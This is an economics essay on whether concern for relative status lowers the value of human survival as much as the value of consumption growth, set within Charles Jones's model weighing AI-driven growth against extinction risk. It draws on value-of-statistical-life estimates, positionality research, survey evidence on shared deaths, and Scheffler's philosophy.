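# Do Status Concerns Lower the Value of Survival as Much as the Value of Growth?

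## What is being compared, and why is growth for everyone worth less than a raise for one person?

Advanced artificial intelligence may make almost everyone much richer, and it may also kill everyone. Economists who study this prospect treat it as a gamble that offers extra consumption, meaning the goods and services people use, at some risk of human extinction. Charles Jones (2023) points out in *The A.I. Dilemma* that the gain and the risk are correlated, since an AI able to raise living standards profoundly is also the most likely to be dangerous. Comparing the two requires a common unit, so economists must first work out how many dollars a year of life is worth.

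People judge what they have partly against what others have, so growth that makes everyone richer is worth less than each person's eagerness for a raise suggests. Economists have worked out what this means for taxes, public spending and climate policy, but what it means for extinction is less obvious. Status concerns lower the value of growth, but they may also lower the value of being alive, if people's enjoyment of life depends partly on their standing among others. Whether status concerns make the gamble more or less attractive depends on which value falls more.

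### A common unit for consumption and life

Economists describe the welfare a person gets from a year's consumption, c, with a utility function, u(c). These functions normally have curvature, meaning that each extra dollar adds less welfare than the one before. With logarithmic utility, going from $20,000 to $40,000 a year adds as much welfare as going from $40,000 to $80,000, so a dollar in the higher range counts half as much. The parameter γ measures how fast the benefit of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. When consumption doubles, that benefit halves if γ = 1, the logarithmic case, and falls to a quarter if γ = 2. If γ is above 1, welfare also has a ceiling, however much a person consumes.

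To put death on the same scale, Jones assigns it a utility of zero, though any other number would work. With death at zero, a life worth living must have positive utility, but the curved part of the function does not guarantee that, and it is always negative when γ is above 1. Jones therefore adds a constant, ū, so that utility is ū + log c in the logarithmic case and ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) otherwise. The larger ū is, the more a person loses by dying, whatever they consume.

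Economists estimate the value of survival from the money that people give up for safety. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to cut their own risk of death this year by one in 100,000. Together they pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them dies. Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life, or VSL. It is the rate at which these people trade a little money for a little less risk. The name is unfortunate because none of them has put a price on a particular life, including their own.

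Jones takes a VSL of around $10 million for a 40-year-old American who might live for 40 more years, which works out to $250,000 per year of life. Consumption per person in the United States is around $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six times what the average American consumes in it. The formula for this ratio is v = u(c) / (u′(c) × c). The numerator is the total welfare from a year of life. The denominator is the welfare that year's consumption would provide if every dollar added only as much as the last one, u′(c). If u were linear with no constant added, the two would be equal and v would be 1. It is well above 1 because the first dollars of the year, which buy food and shelter, add far more welfare than the last. Jones compares the difference to consumer surplus, the gap between the most a buyer would have paid for something and its price.

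Using v, both sides of the gamble can be measured in the same unit. For the average American, a 1% chance of losing a year of life is about as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption. If average American consumption today is set to 1, this figure implies that ū is 6 in the logarithmic case and 7 when γ = 2. When γ = 2, welfare today is 6 and the ceiling is 7, so even infinite consumption would improve a year of life by only one sixth. Jones uses these values in a model of how much extinction risk AI-driven growth could justify.

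The figure of 6 is an average for one rich country. Because v rises with consumption whenever γ is 1 or more, poor people would, on Jones's account, be readier to gamble than rich ones. The figure is also private, in that a person who pays $100 for a little safety gives up $100 of their own consumption while everyone else's stays the same. This matters only if people care how their consumption compares with that of others, which a standard utility function leaves out.

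### Comparison with others

People have relative-consumption preferences when their welfare depends both on their own consumption and on how it compares with other people's. The idea is old. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that an English person would have been ashamed to go out without shoes and a linen shirt, a standard of dress specific to that time and place. Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that people acquire goods to display and improve their rank as well as to consume them. The economist James Duesenberry built relative income into a theory of saving in 1949.

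In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into two classes. Absolute needs are those people feel regardless of how others are doing. Relative needs are those whose satisfaction lifts a person above others. Keynes expected growth to satisfy the absolute needs within a century or so, but thought the relative ones might be insatiable, "for the higher the general level, the higher still are they."

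Relative needs can also arise without envy or vanity. *The Social Contingency of Wants* (Brekke and Howarth, 1998) gives several examples. In one, taken from Amartya Sen, a school system sets television programmes as coursework because most households own a set, and pupils from poor families without one fall behind. In another, shops and employers in Los Angeles choose locations that suit people with cars, so a person without a car finds it hard to get to work or buy groceries. In these cases, other people's consumption changes what a person's own consumption can do for them, even if no one cares about rank. Some things are also in fixed supply by definition. Only five hundred people can run the Fortune 500 companies, however rich the country becomes.

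*The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab* (Freer, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) also finds this motive in an experiment. Participants earned money at a task that required effort and could spend some of it on digital decals, which other members of their group could see but which had no other use. Spending on decals rose roughly one-for-one with the group's average spending. It was higher when participants could see who had bought what, which suggests a wish to be seen (Veblen's motive), but comparison also mattered when participants were anonymous. The experiment shows that people will spend money they have earned on relative position alone, but because decals serve only for comparison, it cannot show how much of ordinary consumption is of this kind.

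### One raise, or the same raise for all

Economists usually write these preferences in one of two ways, both of which compare a person with the average. In the ratio form, what counts besides own consumption is own consumption divided by average consumption, C. With logarithmic utility and the constant for being alive, this gives

u = ū + log c − α log C.

It can also be written as ū + (1 − α) log c + α log(c/C), which puts a weight of 1 − α on consumption itself and a weight of α on consumption relative to the average. Brekke and Howarth omit the constant ū, which they don't need, and add a term for leisure. In the difference form, a person's welfare depends on their own consumption minus a fraction of the average, so u = u(c − αC). If α = 0.4, a person who consumes $40,000 among others who do the same has an effective consumption of $24,000.

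Now let one person get a 10% raise and spend it. The average hardly moves, because one person is a tiny part of it. In the ratio form, welfare rises by

log(1.1c) − log c = log 1.1 ≈ 0.095.

If everyone gets the same raise, C goes up by 10% as well. Each person gains log 1.1 from their own consumption and loses α log 1.1 from everybody else's, which leaves

(1 − α) log 1.1.

With α = 0.4, that is about 0.057, which is what one person would get from a 5.9% raise that nobody else received. Each person would benefit from the other four percentage points or so only if other people's incomes did not rise too.

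The difference form gives the same answer for small changes. If only the person with $40,000 gets an extra $4,000, that person's effective consumption rises by the full $4,000. If everyone gets an extra $4,000, it rises by $4,000 less 40% of $4,000, or $2,400.

Imagine a town of 1,000 people in which one resident consumes an extra $100. Average consumption rises by 10 cents. With α = 0.4, each of the other 999 residents is worse off by the equivalent of 4 cents. Their losses add up to about $40, so the town as a whole gains about $60. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2009), in *Conspicuous Leisure*, describe this loss as an externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the decision. Each unit of private consumption creates an externality equal to the average degree of positionality. In the simplest version of their model, a government that wanted people to take this loss into account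 would set the marginal income tax rate equal to α.

Extra consumption has two values. The private value is what it is worth to one person when everyone else's consumption stays the same. The social value is what it is worth per person when everyone's consumption rises together, and it equals the private value times (1 − α).

*Discounting and Relative Consumption* (Johansson-Stenman and Sterner, 2013) defines the degree of positionality, α, as the fraction of the utility from the last dollar consumed that comes from increased relative consumption. When α is 0, comparison is irrelevant, and as α approaches 1, only comparison matters. In the estimates the paper reviews, the average α is around 0.5 in surveys, while Lawrence Goulder and Ronald Wendner argued for a value between 0.2 and 0.4. Data on reported happiness suggest a much larger value, close to 1.

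Estimates of α vary widely, partly because everyday economic behaviour may not reveal it. Brekke and Howarth show this for the ratio form. A person deciding how much to work or save can't influence average consumption, C, so the term α log C is a constant and drops out of the decision. People with α = 0 and people with α = 0.75 would work the same hours and buy the same things. But the outcome that is best for all of them does depend on α. When Brekke and Howarth added relative consumption to DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the world economy, the share of active time spent working that gave the highest welfare fell from 34% to 11% as α rose from 0 to 0.75.

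An average works reasonably well for growth that raises all consumption in the same proportion, even though it may be a crude stand-in for the comparisons people really make. Freer and colleagues tested seven models against their data and found that the best one had people compare themselves with each member of the group separately, with envy of those above and pride towards those below having different effects. But proportional growth keeps the ratio between any two people's consumption the same, so a person who cares about ratios does not rise relative to anyone, whoever they compare themselves with.

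### Goods that everyone buys together

The gap between private and social value matters for public goods, which people can only buy jointly, such as a flood barrier or a stable climate. The textbook rule is to add up what each person would be willing to pay and provide more until the sum equals the cost. Ng (1987), in *Relative-Income Effects and the Appropriate Level of Public Expenditure*, argued that this rule leads to too little public spending when relative income matters. Money spent on a public good is not spent on private consumption, which harms others through comparison, so public spending has an indirect benefit that the ordinary calculation probably leaves out.

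Suppose each resident would pay at most $60 for a flood barrier if no one else paid. A resident who pays alone can buy less and also falls behind the neighbours. If everyone pays $60, each resident can still buy less, but no one's relative standing changes. With α = 0.4, giving up a dollar when everyone else does too lowers a resident's wellbeing by only 60% as much as giving it up alone. Each resident would therefore pay up to $60 / 0.6 = $100 if everyone else paid the same. A barrier costing $80 a head would fail the usual test, because $80 is more than the $60 each would pay alone, even though every resident would be better off with it.

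The general rule is to divide private willingness to pay by (1 − α). Brekke and Howarth's *Status, Growth and the Environment* (2002) took Ng's analysis further, and Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman's *State-Variable Public Goods and Social Comparisons over Time* (2013) extended it to goods that build up or wear down over many years, with the climate as the main example. In their model, the benefit of the public good in each future period is multiplied by that period's value of 1/(1 − α). If the government cannot observe people's earning ability and has to design its income tax around that, the model includes a further term. This term can raise or lower the benefit, and it disappears under some standard assumptions about leisure.

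Dividing by 1 − α is right only for private willingness to pay, meaning what individuals would give up on their own. Survey researchers often ask instead how people would vote in a referendum in which everybody would have to pay the same amount. Respondents who take that question seriously have already considered that their neighbours will be poorer too, so dividing again would count the effect twice. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman find that the factor 1/(1 − α) then disappears from the rule. Their earlier paper, *When the Joneses' consumption hurts* (2008), reached a similar conclusion for a static economy. A VSL based on what individuals give up for their own safety is private, so by this reasoning it needs the correction. Robert Frank and Cass Sunstein based an argument about safety regulation on that correction.

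The correction can be large. *Positional goods, climate change and the social returns to investment* (Davis and Skott, 2011) gives an example in the difference form. Society can put money either into ordinary investment or into protecting the environment. Ordinary investment earns 6% a year for fifty years, so one dollar grows to about 20. It also does environmental damage that costs about 8 dollars, which lowers the return to 5% before status comparisons are counted. With α = 0.5, the 20 dollars of private consumption are worth only 10 when everybody has them, but the damage still counts as 8 because a shared environment gives nobody an advantage over others. That leaves about 2 dollars, so protecting the environment has to earn only about 1.5% a year to be the better investment.

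A lower risk of human extinction is a pure public good, since no one can buy it for themselves alone, so it is natural to apply the same division to the value of a life-year. The result that follows comes from adding the term −α log C to Jones's logarithmic utility function. It is not Jones's own result, because his model leaves out relative consumption.

Let average consumption today equal 1, so that both logarithms are zero and the welfare of a year of life is ū. When only one person's consumption changes, their welfare changes at a rate of 1 per proportional change in consumption. The private value of a life-year is then ū / 1, so ū must be 6 to match the observed figure. When everyone's consumption changes together, the rate is 1 − α. With α = 0.4, a life-year is worth 6 / 0.6 = 10 years of consumption. A person acting alone would pay about 6% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1% chance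 of losing a year of life, but people acting together should each pay about 10%.

The difference form, u = ū + log(c − αC), also gives 10. When only one person's consumption rises, their welfare rises at a rate of 1/(1 − α), or 1.67, because a small percentage increase in c is a larger percentage increase in c − αC. A year's welfare must then be 10 to match the observed value of 6. When everyone's consumption rises together, the rate is 1, so the value is 10 divided by 1, or 10.

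Both versions assume that a year of life lost in an extinction is worth as much as a year lost by one person who dies while everyone else lives on. The figure of 6 comes entirely from individual deaths in which others survive. If part of the welfare included in that figure depends on status relative to others, that part may not count when everyone dies. There are three possible answers to whether it should.

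Status concerns may lower the value of survival less than the value of growth. In the ratio-form calculation, survival loses nothing and growth loses 40%, so a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption instead of 6, and the gamble looks worse than it would to an economist who ignored status. Survival may instead lose the same 40%. A year of life would then count for 3.6 instead of 6 and growth for 0.6 instead of 1, so the ratio would still be 6 and status concerns would not affect the decision. Survival may also lose more than growth. If a year of life lost half its value and counted for 3, it would be worth 5 years of consumption, and people who care about status should accept a greater risk of extinction for the sake of growth than people who do not.

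## Does the loss from extinction shrink because comparisons end when everyone dies?

Extinction would end all rivalry over income and rank, so someone who thinks status matters might conclude that part of what it destroys was never worth much. The best argument for this view parallels the one about growth, where each person's hope of getting ahead is offset by everyone else's. Status among the living also cancels out, since one person can be above average only if someone else is below. If people value their lives partly for their status, the total loss when everyone dies should apparently exclude that part.

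Ending these comparisons may even be a gain. Suppose one neighbour consumes $20,000 a year and the other $60,000, for an average of $40,000. In the ratio form with α = 0.4, and in units where a year of life at average consumption is worth 6, comparison lowers the poorer neighbour's welfare by 0.4 × log 2, or 0.28, and raises the richer one's by 0.4 × log 1.5, or 0.16. Together they lose 0.12 from comparison, and that loss would end if they both died. In *The Afterlife* (2012), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler makes the broader point that human extinction would also end cruelty, injustice and pain, which "all go in the plus column". He doubts, however, that many people would respond to the news by weighing the gains against the losses.

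### A person who dies alone also stops comparing

The trouble with this argument is that comparisons also end for someone who dies while everyone else lives. Jones's figure of 6 measures the whole difference between being alive and being dead, so it already includes whatever comparison adds to a life or takes away from it. A year of life is worth 6 + log 0.5, or 5.3, to the poorer neighbour and 6 + log 1.5, or 6.4, to the richer one, which makes 11.7 together. Without envy and pride the total would be about 11.8. If both die, the loss is 11.7, and anyone who takes off a further 0.12 for the end of envy is counting it twice. (These figures, like those below, come from adding relative consumption to Jones's utility function. They are not his own.)

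The parallel with growth fails for a related reason. For a person of average means, 40% of the value of a raise comes from moving ahead of others, which won't happen if everyone gets the raise. Surviving the year doesn't move that person ahead of anyone. It leaves them at the average, where the term for relative standing, α log(c/C), is zero. The value of 6 therefore includes no gain in position that could cancel out, provided that ū, the constant for being alive, doesn't itself depend on comparison. Whether it does depends on the choice of zero point.

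In the difference form, comparison makes even the average person worse off, since $40,000 among equals counts as only $24,000. But the VSL is estimated from the choices of people who already live with that loss and still pay for safety.

For someone who cares only about their own welfare, then, dying alone and dying with everyone else are equally bad. Jones relies on this when he treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, because either way each person has a 10% chance of dying. He adds that many people feel the two should not be equivalent, and that this could justify more caution. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, give the equivalence a formula. If a person runs a risk m of dying alone in each period and a risk M of dying in an extinction, a selfish person gives consumption t periods from now a weight of

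(1 − m)^t (1 − M)^t.

Swapping m and M changes nothing. Relative consumption doesn't alter this either, as long as the individual deaths leave average consumption where it was.

### What one death does to everyone else's standing

Some deaths do change average consumption. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, the average is $40,000 a year. If a resident who consumes $200,000 a year dies and their income disappears with them, the average among the remaining 999 falls by about $160, or 0.4%. With α = 0.4, each survivor gains about 0.0016 in welfare, or about 1.6 in total.

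In general, removing one of N people lowers the average by a proportion of about (c/C − 1)/(N − 1). Each of the N − 1 others gains α times that, so together they gain

α(c/C − 1).

When someone who consumes five times the average dies, the average falls and the others gain 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 a year, while the person who dies loses 6 + log 5 = 7.6. The town as a whole still loses 6 a year. The death of an average person has no effect on anyone's standing. When someone at a fifth of the average dies, the average rises and the others lose 0.32, on top of the 4.4 lost by the person who dies. These figures assume that no heirs spend the dead person's money. If heirs spend all of it, average consumption rises slightly, even when the person who died was rich.

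Across the whole population, the gains from removing rich people exactly offset the losses from removing poor people, because the values of c/C − 1 sum to zero.

Even without this cancellation, the loss from extinction would be the sum of everyone's total welfare. The effects of comparison need not cancel in other models. The model that best fitted the experiment by Freer and colleagues, for example, gave envy and pride different strengths. Suppose that two rivals each have a welfare of 5, but either would have 6 without the other. If one dies, that person loses 5 and the survivor gains 1, a net loss of 4. If the survivor then dies too, the further loss is 6, which brings the total to 10, the sum of what they had to begin with. The total is more than twice 4 because no one is left to benefit from the second death.

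### Survival as something to compare

People might compare survival as well as consumption. They might want to outlive others, or mind death less if everyone else died too. If so, part of what they pay for their own safety is to avoid dying while others live, and they would not pay that part to avert a danger that kills everyone.

An example shows how strong this preference would have to be. Suppose a person would pay $100, with no one else paying, to cut their risk of dying while everyone else survives by one in 100,000. If, setting aside any concern for the other lives, they would also pay $100 on their own for the same cut in the risk of dying along with everyone else, the argument of the previous paragraphs stands. If they would pay only $60 for that second cut, survival loses the same 40% as growth. Status concerns would make the gamble more attractive only if the person would pay less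 than $60.

Dying with everyone else is no smaller a loss in experienced welfare than dying while others live on. A dead person does not feel outlived, and misses the same years of life whether or not others survive. Any difference has to come from preferences about what happens after one's death. Such preferences are common, and Scheffler cites wills and bequests as evidence of them. So one cannot dismiss a preference for a shared fate merely because nobody will be alive to see it satisfied.

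It seems unlikely that people generally want to outlive others. As Scheffler notes, few people hope to outlive all their friends and loved ones, partly because those who die first escape the grief. Some people may want to outlive a particular rival, but that is a small part of most people's reasons for staying alive.

It is more plausible that people mind death less when others die with them. Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2008) write in *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity* that "it is the rare individual who prefers to die alone," though they offer no data. In one of their examples, a boat with four passengers is sinking and has a lifeboat for two. The skipper can draw lots for the places, so that two people certainly die, or put all four in the lifeboat, with an even chance that it sinks and kills them all. Each passenger has a 50% chance of dying either way. Someone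 who thinks it fairer for people to share a fate would put everyone in the lifeboat, while someone who wants to avoid catastrophes would draw lots.

In surveys, people tend to prefer that deaths happen together rather than separately. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviews studies that hold the expected number of deaths roughly constant and vary how many people die at once. Of the 19 results it lists, 13 show a preference for bunched deaths, three show a preference against them and three are mixed. In one study, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground. Only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

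We can learn little from these answers about how people see their own deaths. The respondents were choosing for others, as a public official might, and most of the problems involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. They also had other reasons to accept bunching. In a study by Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin, 52 of 53 people preferred to give 100 islanders the same small dose of a scarce serum rather than give half of them a double dose and the rest nothing, and their choices almost perfectly matched their judgments of which option was fairer. People also become numb to large numbers, so 1,000 deaths may seem less than ten times as bad as 100. Choices also depend heavily on wording. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, 78% chose to gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, but 72% chose the certain result when the same options were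 described in terms of lives saved.

Experiments with money come closer in one respect, because the participants themselves have something at stake. In *Social Preferences under Risk*, Gaudeul (2015) had people choose between a sure payment and a lottery that also decided what another participant got. In some lotteries both people won or both lost, while in others one won and the other lost. A significant minority disliked the lotteries with unequal results, even when the screen showed the pair's total winnings instead of the two amounts side by side. Some earlier experiments had found this dislike and others had not. Rheinberger and Treich also describe a study in which people would pay more to insure against losses that strike individuals independently than against losses that strike everyone together.

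The insurance result is the best evidence here that sharing a loss makes it easier to bear. But someone who loses money alone has to go on living among people who didn't, so the result may reflect an experience that death rules out. Sharing a fate might also make it seem worse. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner valued preventing extinction at $336 quadrillion, using a VSL of $28 million for each of 12 billion people. Rheinberger and Treich explain that he chose such a high VSL to reflect the horror of extinction. A modest discount for dying with everyone else is possible, but none of this evidence suggests one as large as 40%.

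### What is left when only one person dies

The US president and vice president do not travel together, so that one of them will be left to govern if a plane crashes. A family may be wiser to fly together. Rheinberger and Treich quote an example from the economist Thomas Schelling in which a family of four has to fly and one of the four available aircraft is defective, but no one knows which. If they take separate planes, one of them will die and three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a three in four chance that they all live and a one in four chance that they all die, but none of them will lose the others. Each person's own risk is the same either way. A sudden extinction would leave no one to grieve, as when the family's shared plane crashes, but it would also leave no one to carry on, which is the danger the president and vice president avoid by flying separately.

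Extinction leaves no one to grieve, which is a reason to count it as less bad than the same number of separate deaths. People may pay for their own safety partly to spare their families, and that motive disappears if their families would die at the same moment. It is hard to know how much to deduct, because relatives also want the person to live, and the person's own payments may not fully reflect this. Long, in *Estimating an Altruism-Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life*, points out that the conventional VSL could be too high or too low as a measure of what a life is worth to everyone who cares about it. Whatever its size, the deduction does not depend on status concerns, so it would be the same if α were zero.

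But someone who dies may leave children, so people who care about their family line have some protection against their own deaths that they don't have against extinction. Growiec and Prettner show this by replacing the selfish person in their model with a dynasty that values the welfare of all its members. If births exactly replace deaths, the risk of individual death, m, drops out of the discount rate and only the risk of extinction, M, is left. With both risks at 1% a year, a selfish person discounts the future at about 2%, half of it because of extinction, while the dynasty discounts at 1%, all of it because of extinction. Because extinction risk raises the discount rate, people who recognise a high risk become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it.

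Whether the unborn lose anything is a separate question. The Australian economist and politician Andrew Leigh (2026) contrasts two views in *The economics of human extinction*, a lecture at the University of Tasmania. On the total view, extinction also destroys the welfare of everyone who would have lived later. On a person-affecting view, it harms only people who are alive. Many people seem to think mainly about present deaths. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States and found that they wanted to prevent extinction but did not consider it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wiped out humanity. Derek Parfit had predicted this reaction but disagreed with it because of the future that extinction would destroy, as Schubert (2018) explains in *Psychology of existential risk*.

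Scheffler offers a reason to care about that future which doesn't depend on the interests of the unborn. He imagines that you will live a normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. He thinks most people would be dismayed and would lose interest in much of what they do. Researchers now work on cancer, for example, knowing that they may die long before there is a cure, but their work would have little point if everyone else would be dead by then too.

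Scheffler uses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* to set aside grief for loved ones who die early. In the novel, no one dies early, but people have become infertile and no one has been born for more than 25 years. Scheffler finds it plausible that such a world would be full of apathy and despair, and that people would lose confidence in the value of many activities. He calls this the afterlife conjecture, where "afterlife" means only that other people go on living. If the conjecture is right, people's lives depend in some ways more on the existence of later generations than on their own survival.

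Scheffler himself says the conjecture is speculative. The despair might come from the shock of learning that humanity will end, in which case people who had always known this would cope as well as people now cope with being mortal. He doubts this and thinks they would lack confidence in their activities from the start. People might also turn to projects that need no successors and find enough in them to live well. Scheffler accepts that comfort and pleasure would probably suffer least, though in the novel even sex loses its appeal.

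If even part of the conjecture is true, adding up individual VSLs understates the loss from extinction. The people whose choices produced those figures assumed that humanity would continue. When one person dies, others can finish their research or keep up their traditions. Extinction ends those projects along with the lives. If people see the danger coming, they suffer some of the harm while they are still alive, even if the extinction never happens.

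Some of their goals concern status. People want others to remember them, and Scheffler suggests that this makes the future feel like "a party one had to leave early" instead of a gathering of strangers. A novelist who hopes for lasting fame, or a donor who puts their name on a hospital, wants status among people who may not yet be born. The novelist's status can continue after their own death, but it would end if all possible readers died.

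## When do survival and growth lose value in the same proportion?

If everything good about being alive came from consumption, status concerns could lower the value of survival and the value of growth by the same percentage. A year of life would then be worth as many years of consumption as before, and the appeal of the gamble would not change. But if some of life's value doesn't come from consumption, status concerns lower the value of growth without lowering that part, so survival becomes more valuable relative to growth. The size of that part depends on the zero point, the level of welfare at which being alive is as good as being dead.

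### Why the zero point matters

Most economic choices don't depend on where the zero point of utility is. A person whose utility is log c and a person whose utility is log c + 6 would save the same amount, work the same hours and take the same financial risks. They would differ only in choices that affect how long they live. Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, credit this point to the economist Sherwin Rosen, who made it in 1988. At the same consumption, the second person gets 6 more units of utility from each extra year of life, so they will give up more consumption to live longer.

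The economist Philip Trammell draws the same conclusion about data in *Utility Growth and the VSL*. The financial risks people take show how curved their utility function is, and their saving shows how the benefit of an extra dollar changes over time, but neither shows how much better life is than death.

Surveys about status have the same limit. In *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2001) asked 325 students in Costa Rica to choose the society in which an imagined grandchild would be best off. In one society the grandchild earned 300,000 colones a month and the average was 360,000. In the alternatives the grandchild earned more than the average, but usually less than 300,000. A student who would give up 15,000 colones a month of the grandchild's income for that higher relative position, but not 30,000, had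 an α between 0.125 and 0.25. The mean α was 0.45 in the ratio form and 0.40 in the difference form. We can't locate the zero point from these answers, because the grandchild is alive in every society on offer.

The unit of welfare is arbitrary, though the zero point is not. Doubling the welfare of every possible life while leaving death at zero would double both the gain from growth and the loss from extinction, so no decision would change. We can therefore compare how many years of consumption a year of life is worth to people who care about status and to people who don't, but not how much survival is worth to each in absolute terms.

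### A zero point based on what people pay for safety

Jones sets the zero point by choosing the constant ū so that his model matches what people pay for safety. In the ratio form, this choice keeps a year's welfare at 6 for any α, while growth for everyone is worth only 1 − α. This is why the social value of a life-year came to 6/(1 − α), or 10 when α = 0.4.

This result does not depend on logarithmic utility. Let w(c, C) be any function that gives a person's welfare from their own consumption and the average. Let w₁ be the gain from one more dollar of their own, and w₂, which is negative, the effect of one more dollar for everyone else. The private value of a life-year is w/(w₁c). Johansson-Stenman and Sterner show that, when everyone consumes the same, α equals −w₂/w₁. An extra dollar for everyone is then worth w₁ + w₂, or (1 − α)w₁, and the social value of a life-year is

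w / ((1 − α)w₁c),

which is the private value divided by 1 − α.

With logarithmic utility, the difference form also gives 10, but growth for everyone keeps its full value of 1 while a year's welfare rises by two thirds, from 6 to 10. Multiplying both values by 0.6 gives the ratio form's numbers, 0.6 for growth and 6 for a year's welfare. So "growth loses 40%" and "survival gains 67%" describe the same preferences in different units.

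Both forms are simplifications, but neither is unusual. For example, *Consumption Inertia, Peer Comparisons, and Downside Risk* (2026) uses the ratio form to model households that dislike cutting back, with the group's geometric average as the benchmark. The division by 1 − α also has a precedent in work on safety. According to Sunstein's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Relative Position* (2010), Frank and Sunstein argued that a VSL of about $4 million should be raised to between $4.7 million and $7 million to account for relative position.

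The starting figure of 6 is less certain than the division. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025) uses a VSL of $7.4 million, in 2006 prices, and consumption of $38,000 per person. By Jones's method, this makes a year of life worth 4.87 years of consumption. With α = 0.4, the social value would be 8.1, which is lower than 10 but still two thirds above the private figure.

### A zero point based on neutral consumption

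An economist can also set the zero point by naming a level of consumption at which life would be just worth living. Trammell does this with the function log(c/1000), which equals zero when a person consumes $1,000 a year, around the global poverty line. His function leaves out comparison with others. To add it, let c̲ be neutral consumption and suppose that everyone consumes the same amount. In the ratio form, welfare is then ū + (1 − α) log c. For this to be zero at c̲, the constant ū must be −(1 − α) log c̲, so welfare is

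(1 − α) log(c/c̲).

Growth for everyone is worth 1 − α per proportional change, so the value of a life-year is

(1 − α) log(c/c̲) / (1 − α) = log(c/c̲).

If people consume $40,000 a year and neutral consumption is $400, a year of life is worth log 100, or 4.6, years of consumption at every α, because α cancels. Raising α from 0 to 0.4 lowers a year's welfare from 4.6 to 2.8 and the value of growth from 1 to 0.6, a loss of 40% in each case. The losses are equal because all of life's value here comes from consuming more than $400, and comparison reduces that value by the same share whether people already have the consumption or would get it from growth.

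Survival and growth lose value in the same proportion only if neutral consumption describes a whole society, so that life is just worth living when everyone has $400 a year. Someone who wonders whether they could bear to live on $400 may well imagine being poor among people who still have $40,000. Suppose life in that position would be just worth living. Then ū + log c̲ − α log C is zero with average consumption C at today's level, which makes a year of life at today's average worth 4.6 in welfare whatever α is. Status concerns then lower only the value of growth, and with α = 0.4 a life-year is worth 4.6/0.6 = 7.7 years of consumption.

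What people pay for safety provides a test of whether consumption could account for all of life's value. In this model the private value of a life-year is (1 − α) log(c/c̲). To match Jones's figure of 6 with α = 0, today's consumption must be about 403 times the neutral level, which puts neutral consumption at $99 a year. With α = 0.4, log(c/c̲) must be 10, so neutral consumption is only $1.82 a year, or half a cent a day. The lower figures used by Adhami and colleagues imply about $290 with α = 0 and $11 with α = 0.4. (These neutral levels follow from adding relative consumption to the published functions. Neither Jones nor Adhami and colleagues report them.)

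No one could stay alive on $1.82 a year, so the model, taken literally, implies that life would be worth living at any level of consumption that could sustain it. If everyone's consumption fell to $400 a year, the welfare from a year of life would be 6 − 0.6 × 4.6 = 3.2, more than half of today's level. It is easier to believe that much of life's value comes from things such as company, rest and curiosity, which don't depend on how much people buy.

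The test is less informative if utility is more curved. With γ = 2, Jones's function is 7 − 1/c, where average American consumption today is 1. Welfare is zero at a seventh of that, or about $5,700 a year, so we don't need to suppose that life has value apart from consumption. But $5,700 looks too high. Adhami and colleagues put the value of a life-year in 2019 at just under 2 in Ethiopia and 5 in the United States. In their function, this means that Ethiopians consumed about a twentieth as much as Americans. At that level Jones's function gives 7 − 20 = −13, which implies that the average Ethiopian would be far better off dead.

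Status concerns make the curved function easier to accept. If α = 0.4 and Ethiopians compare themselves with one another, the function becomes 7 − 1/c^0.6 when everyone in the country consumes the same amount. Neutral consumption falls to about $1,560, and the average Ethiopian's welfare is about 1. So with γ = 2, consumption alone might explain why Americans pay as much for safety as they do.

In the ratio form, higher curvature also makes survival and growth lose value in different proportions. If γ = 2 and neutral consumption stays at $5,700, raising α from 0 to 0.4 lowers the value of a life-year from 6 to 3.7 years of consumption, so survival loses more than growth. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner show that, in this form with γ above 1, utility is less curved for society as a whole than for one person. Here the curvature for society falls from 2 to 1.6. A life-year is worth several years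 of consumption because the first dollars people consume are worth much more than the last, and lower curvature narrows that difference. In the difference form, α cancels at any γ as long as the function u stays the same.

An economist who starts from people's safety choices would not get the 3.7. Raising α to 0.4 while keeping neutral consumption at $5,700 would make the private value of a life-year 2.2, but the observed value is 6. To match that, the economist would have to lower neutral consumption to $1,560, and the social value would again be 10.

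### When only rank matters

Freer and colleagues distinguish models in which people compare themselves with the average from models in which only their rank counts. In a simple rank model, each person's welfare is r − ½, where r is the share of other people they outrank. Growth that keeps everyone in the same order is worth nothing. The average life is also worth nothing, because the ranks above the middle offset those below it. Survival and growth both lose all their value, so the ratio of their values is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The ratio form gives a similar result when α = 1 and there is no constant, because welfare is then log(c/C), which is zero for anyone at the average.

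Some people do answer surveys as if only relative position mattered. In the Costa Rican study, 31% of the students had an α above 1, and 44% had an α below 0.1. Alpizar and colleagues suggest that some of these students may have followed a simple rule to save effort or to confirm their self-image as people who do or don't care about status. But they did not ask even the students who always put the grandchild's rank first whether a grandchild of average rank would be better off dead.

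What people pay for safety is much better evidence on that point. If welfare were r − ½ and death were zero, a person in the middle would pay nothing to stay alive, and everyone in the lower half would be better off dead. But people of average means do pay for safety. The model could still hold if they paid only to avoid being outlived, but that is unlikely to be most people's reason for staying alive.

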